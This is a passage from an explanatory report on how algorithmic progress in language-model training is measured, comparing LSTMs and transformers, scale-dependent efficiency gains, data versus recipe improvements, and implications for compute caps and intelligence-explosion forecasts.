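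| Newer component | Replaces | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main computation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler type of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
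| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

(Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, position encoding tells the model where each token stands, and the activation function is the non-linear step inside a layer.)

All of these gains are below 2. The SGD result is especially sensitive to tuning, since other researchers have found that SGD nearly matches Adam, AdamW's predecessor, with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used those recommended settings and still found a gap. They expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text passages, which were only 128 tokens in these experiments.

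If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the total gain. To test this, the researchers built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55 times from the Retro transformer to the modern one, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. The researchers attribute this to the older components suiting one another, so that an old component does more harm in a modern model than in its original setting.

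Much of this shortfall may come from how Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains. They took the single gains from individual training curves, but 1.33 and 7.9 from scaling laws fitted to many runs. When they use individual training curves for the combined changes too, they get 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. The figure to compare with 5.9 would then be about 7.8, not 21.7, so multiplying single gains would still overstate the total, but by about a third instead of a factor of nearly three.

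### A second set of ablations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar experiments on larger models. They used nanoGPT, an open-source version of GPT-2, at two sizes of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one technique at a time to a baseline and trained every version for 50,000 steps on web text. They measured the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model needed to reach the changed model's best loss.

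| Technique | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last three single techniques change attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones. FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data in the chip's memory. Its gain in operations is about zero, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. A measure based on FLOP misses this kind of progress. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, and sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens.

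Using the three techniques at the top of the table together gives almost the product of their separate gains. That product is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, and the measured combined gains are 3.48 and 1.80. This is another reason to doubt that inventions overlap as strongly as the comparison of 7.9 with 21.7 suggests, though three techniques are a small sample.

Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. Before running the experiments, they classified sparse attention as compute-dependent because it helps most with very long texts at high compute, and multi-query attention because it makes models more efficient to run, which matters more as models grow. They found that both techniques hurt training in the smaller model and were roughly neutral in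 the larger one, and they took this as support for the classification. However, the figures for the larger model are inconsistent. With sparse attention, it reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. It must have passed the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, so its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The result for multi-query attention has the same problem.

The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may be due more to the short training than to the techniques, because the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 steps to converge. Two model sizes so close together can't show how a gain changes over many orders of magnitude.

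Both sets of experiments find modest gains in small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that innovations they did not test add less than another factor of 10, which would make the total less than 100-fold at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold estimate. Either the regression greatly overestimated progress, or some innovations yield much larger gains with more compute.

### Scaling LSTMs and transformers

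Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes to see whether the gains grow. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same tokenizer and trained on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each design. At eleven widths, they tried eight learning rates in runs with 5% of the normal token budget. They fitted a curve to the losses to find the best rate at each width, then a second curve to predict the best rate for a model of any size.

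The main runs used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. The researchers then took the lowest loss that any size of model had reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

| Design | A | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the compute |
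|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the inventions that separate them give a roughly constant gain. Separate runs with SGD instead of AdamW also showed little difference in the exponent. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

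The fitted laws show how quickly the gap would widen. The figures below compare the LSTM with the Retro transformer, using the rounded coefficients published in the paper.

| Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 29 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,400 |

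Only the first row is close to what the runs could test directly. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer about 2 × 10¹⁷, by the 6ND approximation.

### From small models to the 2023 total

The last row of the table corresponds to the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, taken from the trend for notable models. At that level, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, with compute split between parameters and data by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. Switching to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues multiplies the gain by another 3.7. This second factor is calculated from the published Hoffmann constants rather than measured, but it agrees with the 2- to 4-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated for the same change in large models.

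Together, the two steps give a gain of about 1,300-fold. Most of the remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from the post-2017 components and from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The gain from mixture-of-experts models is an estimate taken from the literature. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two large steps account for 88% of it on a log scale.

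The experimental total of 3,360-fold is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the gap, but it may not need an explanation. Over nine years, a 3,360-fold gain is a doubling every 9.2 months, compared with 7.5 months for a 22,000-fold gain. That difference is small compared with the regression's 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

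The choice of compute level matters about as much. Chinchilla, released in 2022, used about 45 times the compute assumed for 2023. Under the fitted laws, the gain from LSTM to transformer would be about 3.5 times as large at Chinchilla's compute, which would close more than half of the gap on a log scale.

(The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 and a gap of 3.2. A summary from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, still describes that version. Its figure of 91% for the share of the two large steps refers to compute of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the level assumed for 2025.)

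### How far to trust the extrapolation

The fits cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute. Reaching the 2023 level means extending the transformer's line by nearly five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by about eight. The lines fit very well within the tested range, and the reported margins of error on the exponents are at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues consider those margins a minor part of the uncertainty and expect more of it to come from the tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data.

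Their sensitivity analysis changes the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, which is roughly equivalent to changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.060 or 0.074. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays at its measured value and only the slope from there changes, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860.

They also report a much wider range, from 17 to 2.16 million, which comes from changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient A fixed. This rotates the line around its value at 1 FLOP, so it also changes the predicted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, even though the experiments measured those losses. The narrower range is therefore more useful. It includes 22,000, so the experiments are consistent with the regression estimate but don't confirm it. The ends of the narrower range correspond to doubling times of about 12 and 7 months over nine years.

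The 25% change is a scenario, not a confidence interval, but errors of that size are plausible. Another group that used the same tokenizer and slightly different data found transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. That spread is about half the difference between the modern transformer and the LSTM. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 is well above that range. Exponents measured in one set-up should be easier to compare than exponents from different studies, provided the researchers tuned each design equally well.

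Equal tuning is hard to guarantee, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and there is little literature on scaling LSTMs. For example, the 2017 LSTM recipe that Gundlach and colleagues started from included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small data set. When they turned dropout off, the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters fell from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM's fitted scaling law, getting the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times as much compute, which is about the size of the 7.9-fold gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer. Another improvement of similar size could remain undiscovered, and it would change the extrapolated total even more if it raised the exponent.

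The LSTM also has only one layer at every size. A two-layer version did worse at all the scales tested and had a lower exponent, so one layer looks right for small models. This is much less certain for an LSTM trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which might well need more layers. If it does, the one-layer fit underestimates how well the LSTM would perform and therefore overestimates the transformer's gain.

Other choices affect the estimate in both directions. The LSTM's training adjusted the network using connections across at most 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer patterns. But the 128-token passages probably favour the LSTM, since transformers are better suited to long texts. Ho and colleagues suggest that the gain for transformers might be larger in tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context. The LSTM was also trained with the AdamW optimiser and a cosine schedule, which developers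 in 2012 did not have, so the total leaves out some of the progress made before the transformer appeared.

A last problem concerns the meaning of the total. The combined gain of about 1,300 roughly matches the last row of the table above, which asks how much compute an LSTM would need to equal a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. One can also give the LSTM 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and ask how much less a transformer would need to match it. By the same rounded fits, the answer is about 230 times less. Both are legitimate compute-equivalent gains, and they differ because the gain grows with compute. (The formal definition in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fixes the older method's compute, which would give the smaller number.)

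### How much did the transformer contribute?

The transformer is the largest item in the experimental total, and Ho and colleagues had already estimated its value from published models. They added one constant to their augmented law, which multiplies both the size penalty and the data penalty for transformers and leaves other designs alone:

L = σ(γ) · (A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β)

The function σ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1, so the predicted loss is always lower for a transformer than for a non-transformer with the same N, D and date. In the March 2024 version, the estimated reduction is 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

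To turn this into a compute-equivalent gain, they calculated how far N and D could shrink before a transformer lost its advantage. The loss in their fit falls so slowly with compute that a small percentage is worth a lot. With a compute exponent of about 0.025, a loss that is 4.6% lower is equivalent to 6 or 7 times the compute. Their median estimate was 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, for a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP it was 6.6, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2. (The later estimate of 9.6, given earlier, uses the corrected data.)

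These results are close to the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured at a loss of 5.3, although their figure also includes the newer components. The extrapolated 352-fold gain lies far outside both intervals. The regression could hardly have found such a large gain, because it gives transformers a better constant but the same scaling exponents as LSTMs, so the estimated gain changes very little with scale. Ho and colleagues knew this was a simplification and pointed to earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

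The law's yearly improvement can also include part of the transformer's effect, because the transformers in the collection are mostly newer than the LSTMs. In addition, the published LSTMs are probably mostly small, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP the experimental fits give a ratio of 29, which is inside the regression's main interval.

Comparisons based on machine translation give larger numbers:

| Source | Comparison | Gain |
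|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers with other published language models | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer with LSTM, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Transformer with GNMT (2016), translation | 9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Transformers with other translation systems | 20 to 50 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Transformer with Seq2Seq (2014), translation | 61 |
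| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer with LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352 |

Seq2Seq and GNMT are translation systems built from LSTMs. Hernandez and Brown's estimate drops from 61 to 9 when GNMT, the later system, is the baseline, so much of the 61-fold gain came from progress made before the transformer or from differences between the systems unrelated to the transformer design. Sanderson and colleagues calculated their range from the training compute and translation scores in the paper that introduced the transformer, so it is not an experimental result either. Its upper end comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. Training several networks multiplies the compute used, so this comparison exaggerates the value of the transformer design.

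Gundlach and colleagues contrast their small measured gain with a 60-fold gain from LSTM to transformer, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues mention a 61-fold gain only as an example from the translation comparison by Hernandez and Brown, who round it to 60 in their discussion. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for language models is 7.2-fold. At small scale, the experiments and the regression therefore agree much better than that contrast implies. The disagreement is about how the gain changes at budgets where Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTMs.

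## Why the measured rate depends on scale and on the baseline

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments suggesting that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If it does, no single compute-equivalent gain can describe that advantage. This changes what a yearly rate of progress means, and what the rate implies if compute grows more slowly or stops growing.

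### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, and a new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss. The new method's gain is then f(C). If f changes with C, the new method is a scale-dependent innovation.

Suppose the reducible loss is a · C^(−p) for the old method and b · C^(−q) for the new one, and both have the same irreducible loss. Equal performance means

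a · C^(−p) = b · (C/f)^(−q),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q).

The gain is the same at every level of compute if the exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent.

The rounded fits for the LSTM (39.7 · C^−0.067) and the modern transformer (86.2 · C^−0.093) give an exponent of 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. The last column of the table compares the two designs when both use the compute in the first column.

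| LSTM's compute | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain f(C) | Loss difference at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7 | 0.56 nats |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 49 | 0.64 nats |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 365 | 0.55 nats |

Rounding alone makes these gains uncertain. With exponents that round to 0.067 and 0.093, the gain could be from about 5 to 10 in the first row and from about 220 to 610 in the last. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the rounded fits give a gain of 25, while Gundlach and colleagues report 29. If the first column gave the transformer's compute instead, the first and last gains would be about 15 and 3,600.

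The gain grows about 50-fold down the table, yet the difference in loss hardly changes. At large budgets, extra compute lowers the loss very slowly, so an LSTM needs far more of it to close a similar gap.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that nobody improved on the modern transformer for five years, while developers increased its training compute 4.1-fold each year. In the first year they use 10¹⁹ FLOP, and an LSTM would need about 220 times as much to match the transformer's performance. Five years later they use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and an LSTM would need about 3,400 times as much. The measured gain over LSTMs would grow 15-fold, doubling every 15 months, even though the transformer had not changed.

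The same thing can happen in a regression. Take the simplified law from earlier, in which the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by b for each unit of ln C and by g for each year. If the transformer's true exponent is 0.093 but the fit uses a lower b, the fit attributes the rest of the fall to time:

| b in the fit | Yearly fall attributed to time, g | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|
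| 0.067, the LSTM's exponent | 0.037 | 73% |
| 0.080 | 0.018 | 26% |
| 0.093, the transformer's exponent | 0 | 0% |

If the data covered only transformers of many sizes, the fit would give the right exponent and show no progress. When a law with one exponent is fitted to both LSTMs and transformers, the exponent is a compromise, and some of the transformer's better scaling appears as yearly improvement. The main law of Ho and colleagues has this weakness because it gives all designs the same exponents. How much this raised their estimate depends on the mix of designs and sizes in their data.

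### The change in how developers split compute

The move from Kaplan and colleagues' allocation rule to that of Hoffmann and colleagues also brought a gain that depends on scale. Here the loss under the old rule does not follow a single power law. Gundlach and colleagues write the old rule as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27.

They assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is true and put these values into it. The reducible loss under the old rule is then

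28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.076,

where the first term is the size penalty and the second is the data penalty. With the best split, the reducible loss is (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^0.154. Comparing the two formulas gives the gain from switching rules:

| Compute under the old rule | Gain from the new rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
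| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 26 |

As the compute budget increases, the gain first shrinks and then grows, because the old rule is almost exactly right at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. At smaller budgets it makes models too small, and at larger budgets it trains them on far too little text. Later researchers traced the error to a combination of the small models in the original experiments, a parameter count that left out the embedding table, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

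Ho and colleagues calculated this gain differently. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' own formula predicts, then used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate how much compute would reach the same loss. The gain was 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The table above gives a gain of 26 at PaLM's compute budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

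Much of this disagreement disappears when the gain is calculated from PaLM's actual size and data. The old rule, as written above, would have given PaLM 2.3 trillion parameters and about 180 billion tokens. Google actually used about 780 billion tokens, or 1.44 per parameter, which is a far less extreme split. Putting those numbers into Hoffmann and colleagues' law gives a 3.6-fold gain, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. The 26-fold gain therefore assumes a rule that developers of large models did not follow closely, and a 4-fold gain is a better estimate of what they stood to gain.

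### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. (The rounded fits give 59% for the Retro transformer and 73% for the modern one.) Their gain over dense transformers, which use their whole network for every token, is 2 for every model in the series, so progress measured against that baseline is 0% a year.

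Both rates describe the same models with the same losses. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much more compute it would take to match each model with the methods of 2012. The comparison with dense transformers shows how much mixture-of-experts helps a developer who already uses transformers. Forecasters usually need the second comparison, because developers will start from current methods, and rapid progress relative to an LSTM doesn't show that those methods are improving.

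The 0% figure itself is doubtful. J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but either would mean that the series also improves relative to dense transformers. A gain that doubled with every hundredfold increase in compute would appear as an improvement of 24% a year if compute grew at its historical rate.

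### Testing for changing exponents

Three of Ho and colleagues' specifications allow for the possibility that better methods change the scaling exponents. The table gives the average squared error for each of the three, at its best setting, in the March 2024 cross-validation.

| Specification | How exponents behave | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, the main one | Fixed, with a separate time term | 0.0486 |
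| 13 | Differ between transformers and other designs, with a time term | 0.0501 |
| 14 | Change with the date, with no other progress | 0.0630 |
| 15 | Change with the date, with a time term | 0.0486 |

Specification 14 predicted about as badly as the laws with no progress. Its rate-of-change coefficients were generally only 0.001 to 0.01, so the exponents stayed almost fixed. Specification 15 predicted as well as the main specification but attributed most progress to the ordinary time term. Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents had been negligible in their data and kept the simpler law.

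This test was weaker than it appears. In the printed formula, each exponent equals a constant plus a rate times log Y, where Y is the year. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. Raising an exponent by 0.01 over those years would require a rate of about 1.8 and an offsetting constant of about −14. The regularisation penalises coefficients that large, and even without it an optimiser that starts near zero may never reach them. The way the formula is written could therefore make Specification 14 resemble a law without progress.

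Specification 13 avoids this problem, but the noise in published results could still hide a difference in exponents. In the experimental fits, the loss difference between an LSTM and a transformer stays between 0.55 and 0.65 nats from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP. A law that gives transformers a fixed advantage of 0.6 nats would be wrong by only about 0.05 nats, while the typical error for a single model is about 0.22. The data also include few LSTMs at large scale, where the two curves would be easiest to tell apart. Ho and colleagues were right that changing exponents did not improve their predictions, but they could still have missed a large change in the compute-equivalent gain.

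### If compute stopped growing

A forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year would expect effective compute to keep tripling every year even if training budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues think forecasts such as the *AI 2027* scenario wrongly assume smooth gains of this kind at any level of compute. If part of the measured gain came from using the transformer at increasingly large scale, that part would end when scaling stopped.

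Forethought estimates that between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold along the historical compute trend but only 155-fold for a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively. The 21,400-fold figure does not match the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, but the 155-fold figure is close to it. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the study's current fits give a 91-fold gain from the modern transformer and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, or roughly 180-fold in total.

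Even the 13-month figure overstates the recent pace, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, which developers can do only once. An early transformer is a better baseline for later progress. Relative to the Retro transformer, the newer components and mixture-of-experts together give a gain of about 2.7-fold between 2017 and 2023, or 18% a year. Gundlach and colleagues also cite rough estimates of up to 3-fold for better data and 1.68-fold for better tokenizers. Including these and the 3.7-fold gain from splitting compute better brings the total to about 50-fold, or 92% a year. This is still well below 3-fold a year, but it leaves out many smaller innovations.

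There is also evidence for steady progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and fairly modest target. Transformers were already standard in 2019, so the growing gap between them and LSTMs cannot explain this gain. Methods such as FlashAttention can cut training time without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP may be smaller. The Epoch AI essay adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

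A constant rate also works well as a forecast as long as compute stays on its trend. If compute grows at a steady rate and the gain follows a power of compute, the gain also grows at a steady rate.

A compute slowdown could also make new methods harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent innovation may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with little compute could discard it. Conversely, the Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

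*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this dependence into a formal model. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. The model assumes that compute for experiments drives the discovery of better algorithms, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, and nobody has yet observed a compute slowdown long enough to test it.

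### Small developers and limits on training runs

Gundlach and colleagues argue that larger developers have gained more from better algorithms. For a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they suggest that algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. At the compute level they use for 2023, the total gain from algorithms is 3,360-fold.

This is true of the compute saved, but the loss figures are more favourable to small developers. By the fitted curves, switching from an LSTM to a transformer lowers the loss by 0.56 nats at 10¹⁶ FLOP and by 0.55 nats at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which reduces perplexity by more than 40% in both cases. The small developer gets about the same improvement in prediction but saves less compute, because the LSTM needs less extra compute to catch up at that scale. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is also tiny, enough to train a model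 with about 9 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. For an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP, still far below the largest runs, the fitted compute gain is already about 180-fold.

Scale dependence also matters for policies that limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they also want to restrict algorithmic research. At that pace, five years of research would let a capped run match one that uses 243 times as much compute today. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. Tillman infers that a cap alone would work better than the designers expect, which weakens the case for restricting research.

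The opposite policy, which lets compute grow while slowing algorithmic research, would work less well. Larger runs make the advantage of a scale-dependent method easier to see, so it would be very difficult to keep such a method undiscovered. Tillman argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would notice.

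Both arguments rest mostly on evidence about pre-training loss, while policymakers care about what finished models can do. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tillman suspects that this method also depends on scale, because a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier. Tillman calls the evidence suggestive and says that no one has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues have done for pre-training gains. Until someone does, the 13-month figure is a weak basis for deciding how strict a cap should be.

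### Whether research alone could sustain progress

If AI systems took over AI research, better systems might find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems. This loop would be a software intelligence explosion if progress kept accelerating while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Scale dependence matters to whether that could happen because it affects how much efficiency improves without more compute.

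Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that two kinds of progress must both be fast enough. AI systems must be able to perform a growing share of research tasks, and they must produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks they already perform. The condition for the second is

r = λη/β > 1.

Here η measures how strongly better AI technology raises research output per unit of compute, λ accounts for duplicated work among parallel researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far also doubles efficiency. If r is above 1, each round of research adds more than enough efficiency to support the next, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Tadepalli gives the correction of Hoffmann and colleagues as an example of an easy gain that researchers have already used up.

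The estimate for r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli takes the rates of efficiency progress from earlier studies, including Ho and colleagues', which measured them while compute was growing. His model explicitly leaves out the possibility that limited training compute slows progress. If efficiency at fixed compute doubled every 13 months instead of every 8, and nothing else changed, r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.66. This correction is only illustrative, because r concerns the compute used to run AI researchers, while the 13-month figure comes from the compute used to train models.

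The Epoch AI essay also makes a correction in the other direction. Earlier estimates of the returns to research assumed that efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but the essay's best guess is 10-fold, which would roughly double those returns. Its author still thinks an explosion is less likely given scale dependence, because existing models attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort.

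*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a similarly cautious result with a different model, which also holds training compute fixed. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the gain, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, is about 9% per point, though it has been rising.

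Research also needs compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily additional research labour can replace that compute. In the baseline model, labour and compute are good substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could keep progress going. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they become strong complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. The second version is more accurate if the benefits of the most valuable innovations appear only at large scale. Both versions rely on limited data on compute and wages.

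Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Larger budgets might make methods useful that are useless today, so a world that stopped scaling at 10³² FLOP might have far more left to discover than one that stopped at 10²⁷. This is a good reason to be less confident in forecasts based on past rates, but there is no evidence yet that such methods exist. AI researchers could also get around the limit by finding many small improvements that work at any scale, or by producing better training data, if gains from data depend less on compute.

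## What the algorithmic share contains

It is hard to learn from the augmented law whether gains from better training data depend less on compute than gains from new designs, because the law combines the two. Its time terms absorb everything that lowered measured loss over the years and that N and D do not record. This includes:

- better learning methods, such as new network designs, optimisers and ways of splitting compute
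- better training text, which may be cleaner, better chosen or written for the purpose
- changes in how researchers test models, which can lower a model's published perplexity without making the model any better

Of these, only changes in testing do not count as algorithmic progress. In the simplified law from earlier, where the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by g each year because of time, g is the sum of all these effects:

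g = g_methods + g_text + g_testing

The fit estimates only the combined gains from better data and better algorithms. The law's split between parameter efficiency and data efficiency does not separate them. Effective data grows when the text improves, but also when a new optimiser helps a model learn more from the same text. Cleaner text could also show up as parameter efficiency, if a small model no longer uses part of its capacity on spam. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. Their fit attributed most progress to data efficiency, which Epoch AI considers consistent with improving text but weak evidence for it.

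Filtering also makes it hard to separate better text from scale. Suppose a developer trains on only the best tenth of a web collection. D falls tenfold, which should raise the data penalty by about 10% with the March 2024 coefficients. If the loss falls instead, the law can account for the drop only through the later publication date.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

A direct way to separate the effects of text and methods is to train old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text. Two researchers did this in an experiment published in September 2026, using one recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is heavily filtered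 from a far larger web crawl.

The researchers used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe, collection and budget, they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens, so the results don't include progress in tokenizers or long contexts.

The researchers compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because the models had trained on different text and their losses were not comparable. They trained at least three models with different random seeds for each point on the scaling curves, then found the smallest compute budget at which the newer version matched the older one's score.

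| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text, same recipe | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer recipe, same text | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The six-year gains for text and recipe apply to a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the combined gain of 15 follows from the yearly rate. On a log scale, text accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

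The researchers also trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text collection, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per model. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent and attributed the remaining 12% to interactions and noise.

The gains from the text and the recipe are much less independent when measured in compute than in benchmark points. If the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44, roughly three times the measured 15. Once a model uses the 2025 text, switching to the 2025 recipe multiplies the gain by only about 1.25. Effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply when converted into compute. The Shapley method, which averages over the two orders in which the changes can be made, attributes about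 70% of the combined gain to the text on a log scale.

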